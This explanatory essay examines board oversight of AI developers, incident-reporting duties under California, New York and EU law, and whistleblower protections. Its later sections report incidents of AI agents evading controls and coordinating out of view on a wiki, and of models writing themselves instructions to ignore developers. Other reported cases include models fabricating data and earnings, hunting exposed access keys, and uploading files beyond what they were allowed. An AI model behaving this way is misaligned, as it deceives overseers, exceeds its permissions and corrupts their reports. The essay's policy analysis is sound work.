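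The executives are more exposed to liability, because lying to the board about a review plainly breaches their duty to it. But if the deception worked, the directors are probably blameless, and blameless directors can usually decide impartially whether the company should sue. Under the reasoning that ended the McDonald's case, shareholders then have no right to sue on the company's behalf. Holding the executives accountable therefore depends largely on what the board does when it discovers the deception.

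Shareholders may also have nothing to recover. A derivative suit compensates the company for harm, and a model that was deployed without review but behaved well may have cost the company nothing.

### What a nonprofit board may tolerate

Delaware's oversight cases determine when directors are liable. In *Musk v. Altman*, David Schizer testified about what a nonprofit's board may tolerate from its chief executive. He said a board could not accept a skipped review and a false statement about it, even if the model proved safe, but he based that opinion on facts that Musk's lawyer had asked him to assume.

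American courts allow experts to answer on assumed facts, but such an answer is only as reliable as the assumptions. Schizer's answer is therefore not evidence that either event happened. It also covered both events together, while Murati's account supports only the claim that the false statement was made, so Schizer's answer does not settle what a board should do about that statement alone.

The false statement would arguably be worse than the missed review. A board can make up for a missed review by ordering one. But if it cannot believe what the chief executive says about reviews, it has to check everything, and part-time directors cannot do that for long. The point about a safe outcome also holds, because nobody knew the outcome when they made the decision.

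A nonprofit's directors also have less room to excuse such conduct on commercial grounds. The directors of an ordinary company may weigh the revenue lost by delaying a product, but a charity's directors must put its purpose first. OpenAI's stated purpose is to ensure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity. Because a nonprofit has no shareholders to bring a derivative suit, the outsiders best placed to hold OpenAI's directors to their duties in 2023 were the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based.

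### OpenAI's committee and the attorneys general

Those two officials, Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California, gained more influence in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. Such a company must weigh a public purpose alongside its shareholders' returns. The original nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the business. Jennings and Bonta agreed, on certain conditions, not to oppose the change.

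The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On questions of safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Safety and Security Committee remains a committee of the Foundation, and it can require safeguards or halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. He may attend the company's board meetings as an observer, and he receives the same safety information as its directors.

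That last condition is weak because if executives falsely told the company's directors that a review had taken place, Kolter would hear the same false statement. OpenAI reorganised the committee, which had included Altman for its first few months, in September 2024 and said that company leadership would brief its members on the evaluations of major models. The committee can demand reports, but it is hard for it to demand one on a deployment it has not been told about.

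The committee can get information without the chief executive's permission, but it mostly depends on his staff to learn what to ask about. The assessors whom OpenAI let into the company in November 2026 could be a separate source, if they are allowed to report to the committee directly.

The two boards also share most of their members. At the time of the change, every Foundation director except Kolter, including Altman, sat on the company's board. Directors who sit on both boards are well informed, but they offer little protection if they have all heard the same account.

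Directors have a stronger right to information than an observer does. Delaware law entitles them to inspect the company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to their position. In *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), Vice Chancellor Laster held that a company generally cannot use attorney-client privilege to keep legal advice from one of its own directors, unless, for example, the director and the company have openly become adversaries. A director who hears that lawyers have waived a review can therefore ask to read their advice.

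### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's board, and the trustees may not directly own company stock. The trustees are not directors, so they do not automatically have a director's right to inspect records, but the people they elect do. Management presumably provides the trustees' regular briefings, so the outside reviewers of Anthropic's risk reports, whose selection the trustees approve, are a better safeguard against a hidden decision, provided that the trustees can speak to them alone.

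The company's October 2026 filing to go public described a second centre of power. According to Fortune, the seven co-founders hold, through a company, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the trust's choice of directors. They keep this vote even if they give away their other shares, and each has pledged to give away 80% of them. They lose it once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

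The founders' vote does not help uncover a hidden decision. The founders include Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and other senior staff, so the voters are largely the people the board is supposed to check. The vote does protect the company from investors who might press for faster releases, which is a respectable reason to have it. Public shareholders will have almost no control, though in principle any of them could bring a derivative suit.

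On paper, the directors elected by the trust could dismiss Amodei against the founders' wishes. The trust's power has no end date, but Anthropic can amend the arrangement, so anyone relying on it should find out who must consent to an amendment.

### The dismissal that did not last

OpenAI's directors had all the legal power they needed to remove Altman in November 2023. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, no shareholder could overrule it, and four of its six members voted him out. They announced the decision on a Friday. By Monday Microsoft had offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees eventually signed a letter threatening to leave. Many also had money at stake, because the company had been arranging a sale of employees' shares that valued it at about $86 billion. Murati, whom the directors had made interim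 chief executive, wanted Altman back. They replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch, who held the job for about two days.

The directors could remove the chief executive but could not keep the staff, the partner or a successor. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), in the Harvard Law Review, discusses this weakness, arguing that companies with unusual structures meant to serve society may still drift towards profit because they depend on investors and scarce talent.

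Perhaps the directors handled it badly. OpenAI's March 2024 summary of the law firm's review found that they had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also criticised them for moving quickly, without warning important stakeholders, inquiring fully or letting Altman respond. A better-prepared board that could publish its reasons might have kept to its decision. One case cannot show which explanation is right, but under either, directors should not rely on being able to dismiss the chief executive as their main protection against being misled. Meta's directors can hardly rely on it at all, because Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes and can replace them.

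Smaller powers are easier to use. A board can delay one deployment, remove one executive's authority to approve exceptions, or cut that executive's bonus without forcing hundreds of employees to choose a side over a weekend. Kolter's committee twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, and the staff did not revolt.

### What directors should receive, and from whom

Blue Bell's board had no responsible committee, fixed schedule or compulsory reports, so a board can start by putting those in place. The people closest to the facts should send the reports to the board, with a copy to the chief executive. The deadlines below are suggestions, and no court has set them.

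| What the board receives | When | Who sends it |
|---|---|---|
| List of all deployments, including internal ones, with review reference numbers | Every quarter | Review body's secretary |
| Exception log, and objections that an approver overruled | Every quarter | Review body's secretary |
| Running deployments for which nobody can find a decision record | Every quarter | Internal audit |
| Outside assessors' findings, unedited | When finished | The assessors |
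| A deployment that started without its required review | Within 24 hours | Head of safety, or whoever finds it |
| An approval against the review body's advice, or a claim that someone has waived a review | Before deployment | Chair of the review body |
| An incident that harmed outsiders or in which a model escaped its limits | Within 24 hours | Head of security |
| A question from a regulator or legislator about any of these | Before the company answers | General counsel |

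SB 53 separately requires quarterly summaries for directors of certain concerns that employees have raised.

Directors could receive more records than they can read. Allen accepted that they cannot know every detail of a large business, and a developer may approve hundreds of minor deployments in a quarter. The exceptions should go on the first page, and directors can sample the rest. Suppose that 10 of 200 deployments skipped their review and the list doesn't show it. A director who picks 10 deployments at random and asks for the full records has about a 41% chance of finding at least one that skipped review. Picking 30 raises the chance to 81%. Picking 10 every quarter for a year gives about 88%, if the problem continues at the same rate.

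Directors should also question people without the chief executive in the room. The obvious choices are the chair of the review body, the head of safety testing, the general counsel and the head of security, and it would be useful to include a few engineers who deploy models. The US sentencing guidelines for organisations, which Laster quotes, expect whoever runs a compliance programme day to day to have "direct access" to the board or one of its committees. A good question is "Has anything reached users since we last met without the review it should have had?" The minutes should record the answer and who gave it.

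Chief executives can fairly object that such meetings can encourage staff to bypass their managers and can leave directors with one side of a technical argument. Scheduling the meetings in advance, perhaps twice a year, removes much of the tension because a routine meeting doesn't imply that anyone has done something wrong. The directors should then ask the chief executive to respond to what they hear, unless doing so would expose a source or endanger evidence.

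### When directors learn that they were misled

The directors should first have the company preserve its records, including chats set to delete automatically. On the same day, they should decide whether the deployment may continue. That decision does not depend on who was at fault, and pausing the deployment or limiting it to fewer users may be enough until the review body has finished.

The independent directors then need their own lawyer. The company's general counsel works with the chief executive every day and may also be a witness, as Jason Kwon was in the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo. The directors' lawyer should look for documents that prove the point without relying on the employee who raised it, so that the directors can later give their reasons without exposing a source.

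Next, the executive should have a chance to answer. The directors can put the exact statement beside the review body's record and ask for a written explanation within a few days. An honest mistake is quite possible, especially if several reviews were under way at once. It is less plausible if the executive had received the review body's decision that morning or has made similar mistakes before. While they wait, the directors should check anything important the executive tells them against another source.

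They also have to correct the false information. Any director who missed the meeting should hear what happened, and so should the review body and anyone outside the company who relied on the statement.

The board must largely use its own judgement about how to deal with the executive, and Delaware's courts will rarely second-guess it. McDonald's had a policy of zero tolerance for sexual harassment. After the party in 2018, the audit committee accepted the chief executive's proposal to keep Fairhurst, take away half of his target bonus and have him sign a "last chance" letter. Because he stayed, he was able to harass an employee again a year later, and the company then fired him. The directors escaped liability. A board that keeps an executive who misled it about a safety review should at least take away that person's power to approve deployments, and set a date to check that person's reports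 against other people's records.

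## What companies must report to authorities and the public

A board that learns of a skipped review can keep it inside the company unless a law requires the board to tell outsiders. For the largest AI developers, the main such laws are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Each requires companies to report certain kinds of harm or danger within days or weeks, but none sets a deadline for reporting a skipped deployment review.

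### California: incidents, internal use and truthful statements

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, have extra duties. By outside estimates, training GPT-4 took about a fifth of the computing threshold, so the law would probably not have covered Microsoft's test in India even if it had existed in 2022.

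Developers must report a critical safety incident, which the law defines as any of these events:

- Someone accesses, alters or takes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

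A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

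The developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The report must give the incident's date, explain why it qualifies, describe it briefly and state whether it involved internal use of a model. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can file reports with the office too, but it only has to review those from developers.

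The public can't read these reports, because the law exempts them from California's Public Records Act. The office or the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From 2027 the office must also produce an annual report with anonymised totals. There are so few frontier developers that the office may have to keep the totals very vague to avoid identifying anyone.

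SB 53 also requires large developers to send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and give the office in writing. The law's public reports are due only when a company makes a model available to a third party, so these summaries partly cover models that stay inside the company. But if a developer uses a model internally without assessing this risk, it has no summary to send.

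No frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The ban does not apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

A large developer that breaks any of these rules, or fails to follow its own framework, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue. The maximum for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that just qualifies as large, and far less for the leading developers. The text does not explain how to count violations. A misleading sentence repeated in twenty documents might count as one violation or twenty, and that difference would matter more than the $1 million limit.

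### New York: a shorter deadline

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, after amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Developers will report to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services.

Developers in New York will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to a summary by IRMI, a publisher of guidance on insurance and risk. The period begins when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. The second trigger improves on California's rule, under which a company could argue that it has not "discovered" a critical safety incident while its lawyers are still debating whether the event meets the definition. In New York, that debate will not delay the deadline once the facts are reasonably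 clear.

New York also requires quarterly summaries of risks from internal use, unless the office agrees to a different schedule. The incident reports and summaries are exempt from public records requests, as in California. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The act gives private individuals no right to sue.

### The European Union: two to fifteen days

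Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

The Code of Practice turns this into fixed deadlines for the companies that have signed it. The deadline depends on what the model's involvement led to, directly or indirectly:

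| Outcome | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The time limit for reporting starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved in the harm. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start it, so the company can't wait for proof.

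Published accounts of the EU deadlines differ partly because the AI Act has a separate reporting rule, Article 73, for "high-risk" systems such as those used in hiring or medical devices. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the Article 73 deadlines are 15 days in general, ten if the system may have caused a death and two for a widespread infringement. Article 73 has no five-day category for cyberattacks. Freshfields, another law firm, points out that the European Commission's draft guidance on reporting serious incidents covers only Article 73. A developer of general-purpose models should therefore take its deadlines from the Code.

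After the first report, the company must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report must include a root cause analysis that covers the factors that contributed to what the model did and any failure or circumvention of safeguards. A company that had decided to switch the safeguards off, as OpenAI did for the test that led to the Hugging Face breach, would find it hard to write an honest analysis without mentioning that decision.

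The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties have applied to newly released models since August 2025, but the Commission has only been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, get access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Officials must protect any trade secrets they receive. A company that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, which declined to in 2025, must still comply with Article 55 but may show its compliance in another way.

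### One incident under all the rules

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| **What to report** | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents | Serious incidents |
| **To whom** | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
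| **How fast** | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days |
| **Who may read it** | The office and other authorities it shares the report with | The office and other authorities it shares the report with | The authorities, subject to confidentiality rules |
| **Highest penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

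Suppose a large developer learns at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027 that it lost control of an agent, which then attacked a hospital's computers. A patient was injured, and others are still in danger. The model is already on sale in the EU, and all three laws apply.

The company must warn a suitable authority by 9 a.m. on Tuesday. If the damage to the hospital's systems is serious and irreversible, the AI Office must receive a report by Wednesday. New York's deadline is 9 a.m. on Thursday. If the damage can be repaired, the EU deadline for a cyberattack is Saturday, and California's is Tuesday 16 March.

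The company doesn't need to know everything by then, because the Code lets it mark information as missing and both states accept amended reports. The simplest approach is to write one factual account in time for the earliest deadline, send it to every authority and correct it later. The person in charge should also record exactly when anyone in the company first learned of the model's involvement, because a regulator will calculate the deadlines from that time.

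### When a decision has caused no incident

If a manager lets customers use a model without the review the company's framework requires, and nothing goes wrong, no reporting deadline starts under any of these laws, though some other duties still apply.

SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they review risks and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively internally. A developer must then follow its framework, so skipping a required review is a violation even if the model causes no problems. However, no clause requires developers to report their own violations, so the attorney general, who can penalise them, has to learn of them from someone else.

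A company will often have made a statement about the decision, though. When it releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took to follow its framework. These summaries usually appear in the system card. If they describe a review that never happened, the statement is false, but the good-faith exception would protect the company if the employees who wrote it believed it. The company would find it much harder to claim good faith if it repeated the statement after someone senior had learned the truth.

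In Europe, a company must give the AI Office its risk report on a model by the time it puts the model on the market. The report includes how the company decided to proceed, and the company may redact the office's copy only if national security law requires it. A company that wanted to hide that it had bypassed its decision process would therefore have to mislead its regulator in writing, or at least leave out something important.

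| Duty | Does it reach a past decision if nobody was harmed? |
|---|---|
| Incident reports in all three places | Usually not, because they depend on an event that meets the legal definition |
| Following the published framework (California, New York) | Yes, but the company need not report its own breach |
| No misleading safety statements (California, New York) | Yes, if the company has said something about the decision |
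| Quarterly summaries of internal risks (California, New York) | Only if someone assessed the risk |
| Report on the model to the AI Office (EU) | Yes, for a model on the EU market |
| Root cause analysis (EU) | No, it follows only a serious incident |

A partner's test, like Microsoft's in India, is still a difficult case. Under SB 53, giving a partner a model does not count as deployment if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, so no public report is due. A test on thousands of ordinary search engine users is partly an evaluation and partly a product launch. The company would be the first to decide which purpose was the main one, and would have an obvious reason to call the test an evaluation.

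### DseWiki, clause by clause

OpenAI acknowledged on 5 September 2026 that it had not publicly disclosed its agents' activity on the German wiki, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The company said in its defence that no clear reporting standard existed. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (2026) responded that OpenAI had signed one, the EU's Code, but conceded that the episode did not fit the Code's categories cleanly.

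Most of SB 53's definition clearly doesn't apply. Nobody has alleged that anyone stole or altered a model's weights, and no catastrophe occurred. OpenAI arguably lost control of the agents, but nobody died or was injured as a result.

The clause on deception comes closer to applying. The agents exchanged advice on getting around restrictions and avoiding notice, and they wrote to a website when OpenAI had apparently allowed them only to read. This looks like an attempt to subvert the company's controls, but someone would have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI rather than merely found a gap in its rules. The researchers who found the edits believe the agents were working on research questions. If so, the activity took place outside a test designed to provoke deception.

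The clause also requires the behaviour to demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI could reasonably argue that tips about cheating on an abandoned wiki reveal nothing about a model's ability to kill 50 people. Against this, the law lists evading a developer's control among the routes to catastrophe, and these agents coordinated outside OpenAI's view for about two months. On the public evidence, OpenAI's argument is stronger, so American AI law probably did not require a report. But that conclusion depends on a judgement about risk that nobody outside OpenAI had enough information to make.

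The internal-use summaries might have included the episode if OpenAI assessed what it meant for catastrophic risk. The ban on misleading statements would not have applied to silence, and OpenAI's refusal to tell members of Congress about similar cases was not a false statement. Publicly saying that there had been no similar cases could have violated the ban if OpenAI had known about the wiki and the statement concerned catastrophic risk.

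New York's act was not yet in force. The bill that the state's legislature passed in June 2025 would have fitted the episode better than the final act. It covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, and the wiki edits clearly met the first part of that test. The final act uses California's term, "critical safety incident", so a similar episode in 2027 would probably raise the same argument about catastrophic risk, with a shorter reporting deadline.

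Under the EU's rules, the Code's five-day category covers a serious cybersecurity breach. Anyone was allowed to edit DseWiki, so posting there did not breach its security. Lukasz Olejnik believes the agents also tried to hack the site, which OpenAI disputes. If he is right, the case for a report is stronger, but an attempt that achieved little may not be a serious breach. A volunteer's lost hours are real harm, but hardly "serious harm to property" in the ordinary sense. Nothing suggests that anyone's health or fundamental rights suffered.

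The episode is much closer to the Code's definition of a near miss, which is a situation where a serious incident could have happened but did not. Near misses have no reporting deadline of their own, but a company may have to update its risk report on the model if they materially undermine its reasons for thinking the risk acceptable. A report on a serious incident must also include any patterns from monitoring the model on the market, such as near misses, that the company can reasonably assume are connected to the incident.

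OpenAI's defence is most open to question here. The Hugging Face breach was a cyberattack, so it comes much closer to the five-day category. OpenAI denies that the two incidents are connected, but its agents behaved so similarly in them that the same weakness in training or monitoring may have caused both. A regulator with access to OpenAI's logs could find out whether it did.

OpenAI might also argue that the AI Act does not apply, because the act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Agents writing to strangers' websites were certainly acting in the real world, but it is less clear whether this was testing in the legal sense. Whether the act applies also depends on which models were involved and whether any were already on sale.

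The Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report, but this does not prove that the report was required, because a cautious company may report an event without conceding that it had to. The date of the report would be more informative, but the Commission would not give it. If OpenAI learned of the activity in July, as the researchers infer, and the event had to be reported, even the longest deadline would have expired by mid-August.

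Incident reports under the Code go to authorities, and neither the Code nor SB 53 requires a company to tell the victim of an AI incident. Helmut Leitner could therefore have never learned whose agents had filled his wiki, even if OpenAI had filed every report on time. Data-breach laws often require companies to notify the people affected, but they generally cover personal information, and the agents had mostly left messages for one another.

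OpenAI and others have sought amendments to SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, concludes that California will need to ensure that companies give the government enough information about serious incidents. Judging by the DseWiki episode, one way to do that would be to create a lower class of event for models that evade their developer's controls without causing injury. Companies could list these events in the quarterly summaries they already send, so the state would see patterns without having to treat each event as an emergency.

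### OpenAI's own reporting rules

On 16 September 2026, twelve days after Reuters broke the DseWiki story, OpenAI published the framework it had promised, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of earlier misbehaviour. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes how the framework works.

Any OpenAI employee may flag a suspected case, which the safety and alignment teams then review and assign to one of three tracks. OpenAI will publish a case that is "ready for disclosure" within six business days and one that needs a "minor investigation" within twelve. A "larger investigation" takes longer and will generally involve complex cases that affect third parties. OpenAI may publish a first notice before it finishes investigating, but security concerns, legal duties or the need to warn others first can delay the details. An employee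 who favours disclosure but is overruled by colleagues can take the case to senior leadership.

The six reports contain some striking behaviour:

- An unreleased model in the Astra family wrote instructions to itself into the summaries it used to keep track of its work, including directions to ignore messages from developers. OpenAI found 27 such summaries.
- During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, models tried to conceal mistakes, invented missing historical data and hid mismatches between versions of a source.
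- A model searched public code on GitHub for exposed access keys and tried to use disposable email accounts. When it still could not get the company earnings it had been asked for, it made them up.
- Models twice uploaded data or an image to public file-hosting sites without asking the user.
- Models used an internal store of software packages as a message board, passing requests and answers between training exercises that were supposed to be separate.
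- Agents working together uploaded a workbook to public sites so that other agents could fetch it, although their instructions allowed only local files.

None of these reports describes an injury, so SB 53 would probably not have required most of them. The instructions to ignore developers come closest to being covered, under the law's clause on deception. OpenAI's framework therefore gives the public, under the company's own name, information that no law in California or New York would have provided. According to Fried and Sabin, the framework also favours disclosure when an event's significance is uncertain, which is the right default for early warnings.

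The deadlines are less strict than they look. OpenAI said it had observed the six cases in the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest to October, about eleven months before publication. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI noticed some of the cases late. A promise to publish within six business days is useful only if the company looks for these events and promptly decides which track they belong on.

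DseWiki, the episode that prompted the framework, would probably have gone on the slow track because it was complex and involved a third party. The framework might therefore have set no fixed deadline for it.

The most serious criticism of the framework is that OpenAI alone decides what qualifies. An overruled employee can appeal only to senior leadership. If Reuters' sources are right about the weeks of silence over DseWiki, some of the people hearing the appeal could have a direct interest in the outcome. The company could easily fix this by letting employees appeal to the board's safety committee or to one of its embedded outside assessors. It could also publish how many cases staff flagged, how many it disclosed and how many it rejected. Outsiders could then at least see whether the framework was producing reports at a plausible rate.

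The framework covers how models behave, so if a manager approves a deployment without review and the model behaves well, there is no misalignment to report. A similar rule for deployment decisions could use the same reporting tracks and let any employee flag a deployment that started without its required review.

Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that there was no industry-wide framework with explicit disclosure standards, and that OpenAI hoped its own would inform shared rules. Anthropic has published similar information in risk reports and separate posts, including its account of its models' break-ins. SB 53 requires every large developer to explain in its framework how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, but this requirement does not cover most of what OpenAI reported in September. One company may therefore publish more incidents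 than another only because it has a lower threshold for publishing, so a higher count is not a reliable sign of worse behaviour.

### Enforcement so far

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has complained that OpenAI broke California's law by failing to follow its own framework. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI released in February 2026, shows that such complaints can be hard to prove. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. Safety experts claimed that this rating required safeguards against misalignment that OpenAI had not put in place (Fortune, 2026).

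OpenAI replied that its framework required those safeguards only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said the model had not demonstrated that ability. The dispute was therefore about the meaning of a sentence OpenAI had written itself. Because SB 53 lets each company draft the rules it must obey, and vague rules are easier to comply with than precise ones, companies have some reason to keep their commitments vague. Regulators should be suspicious if revisions make those commitments vaguer.

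The Hugging Face breach would make it harder for OpenAI to use that defence for the models it was testing in July. Fortune noted that the models involved had reportedly operated on their own for days, which would seem to meet the standard for long-range autonomy. The breach does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability in February.

According to The Next Web, 15 states demanded that evidence about the breach be preserved, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was reportedly investigating. Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI and filed his suit in November 2026. The state still has to prove its allegations of inadequate safeguards.

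A $1 million penalty would matter little to OpenAI, but a lawsuit can have larger effects because the state can demand internal documents and question executives under oath, as Musk's lawyers did. If a decision record exists, the state will probably get it. An enforcement case may therefore reveal more about past approvals than the reporting duties do, but only after someone has given the state a reason to investigate.

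OpenAI has responded to critics by arguing that the rule did not apply to GPT-5.3-Codex and that no clear rule existed in the case of DseWiki. Chen was more willing to concede fault. He told Fried and Sabin that models had advanced faster than the company expected, but added that "there are also things internally that we can change and improve".

### What can reasonably stay confidential

Companies have good reasons not to publish everything at once. Naming a browser with an unpatched flaw would help criminals. A detailed account of how a model helped with a biological weapon could teach someone to build one. Training methods and test results may be valuable to competitors, and a company that cannot protect them has less reason to invest in finding problems. A company that announces early may also prompt an attacker to destroy evidence, or may accuse the wrong person.

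California's legislature accepted much of this argument. To justify the exemption from its public records law, it declared in SB 53 that publishing incident reports could endanger people or hamper the response to an incident. Companies might also report less candidly if journalists could request every report the next day. Aviation offers some support for this view. NASA's confidential scheme for pilots and others to report safety problems receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, and NASA removes names before sharing what it learns. Pilots, however, have a personal reason to take part, because reporting can protect them from some penalties for unintentional violations.

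Confidential reports to the authorities address most of these concerns, since an official can read about an unpatched flaw without publishing it. They work less well if the official lacks the staff or expertise to follow up, and the public would have trouble finding that out. The annual totals in California and New York are not detailed enough to judge how well an office handles the reports. A legislature could ask an independent auditor to read a sample of the reports and publish an assessment of how the office handled them.

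For security flaws and open investigations, delay is usually better than permanent secrecy. A 2023 rule from the US Securities and Exchange Commission is a useful model. It requires publicly traded companies to disclose a material cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material, but the US attorney general can allow a delay, initially of up to 30 days, if disclosure would seriously threaten public safety or national security. The company must therefore persuade the attorney general that it needs more time, whereas OpenAI's misalignment framework lets the company decide this itself.

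Narrow redaction suits trade secrets and dangerous knowledge, which may need protection for a long time. SB 53 allows a company to redact the documents it publishes where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. It must also keep the full text for five years, which lets an investigator compare it with the published version.

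These arguments are much weaker for a hidden decision than for an incident. A company can state that it let staff use a model on 3 May, that the required review finished on 12 May and that a vice-president approved the exception, without revealing a security flaw or a line of code. It mainly risks embarrassment or a lawsuit. Companies understandably want to avoid both, but SB 53 does not list either as grounds for redaction.

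## What an employee who knows of a hidden decision can do

Regulators and directors will often learn of a skipped review only if an employee tells them. An employee who discovers one can check the facts, consult a lawyer, report inside the company, go to an authority or go to the press. It is usually best to take these steps in that order, because the later ones are harder to take back. Someone who thinks people are in danger now should not wait for the slower steps.

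### Establishing the facts

Ilya Sutskever's 2023 memo to OpenAI's directors rested partly on secondhand knowledge, which weakened his testimony two years later. An access log, the review body's minutes or an email the employee received is first-hand evidence, while a colleague's story is a reason to look further. It helps to write a dated note that separates what the employee saw, what others told them and what they infer. Often the employee doesn't know whether somebody approved an exception, and an ordinary question to the review body's secretary may settle that.

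Collecting evidence can get an employee fired. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) treats taking documents outside the company's IT system as theft, unless the law protects it. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, for what it called mishandling sensitive information. Wang wrote that she was told she was fired for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). An employee should therefore open only what their job requires, note where the important documents are, and ask a lawyer before copying anything.

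### Legal advice, and what the employee has signed

A company's lawyers represent the company, so the employee needs their own. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or a government official solely to report a suspected violation of law. Cost is an obstacle, but the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a support group founded in Berlin, connects insiders with lawyers who work for free.

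The lawyer should read every agreement the employee has signed. OpenAI used to require departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused stood to lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later told the press about the GPT-4 test in India, refused to sign in 2024 and risked nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

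The news site Vox revealed the terms that May. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to earned equity, but Vox then reported on company documents that included both the threat and his signature. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not take their equity and released most of them from the promise. Whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, to investigate the company's agreements.

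In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law did not help them because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to let employees report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies to tolerate open criticism and not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

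Some of what was requested has happened. OpenAI dropped its exit terms, and California's SB 53 bans contracts that block certain safety reports and requires the largest developers to have an anonymous internal reporting channel. There has been the least progress on the request about publishing, since OpenAI's policy still lists leaks to the media as misconduct.

### What SB 53 protects

A protected disclosure is a report of wrongdoing or danger for which the law forbids retaliation. The California Legislature put SB 53's rules on these reports in a new chapter of the state's Labor Code. They apply to "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses one of two things:

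- The developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk.
- The developer has violated SB 53's rules on safety frameworks, incident reports and truthful statements.

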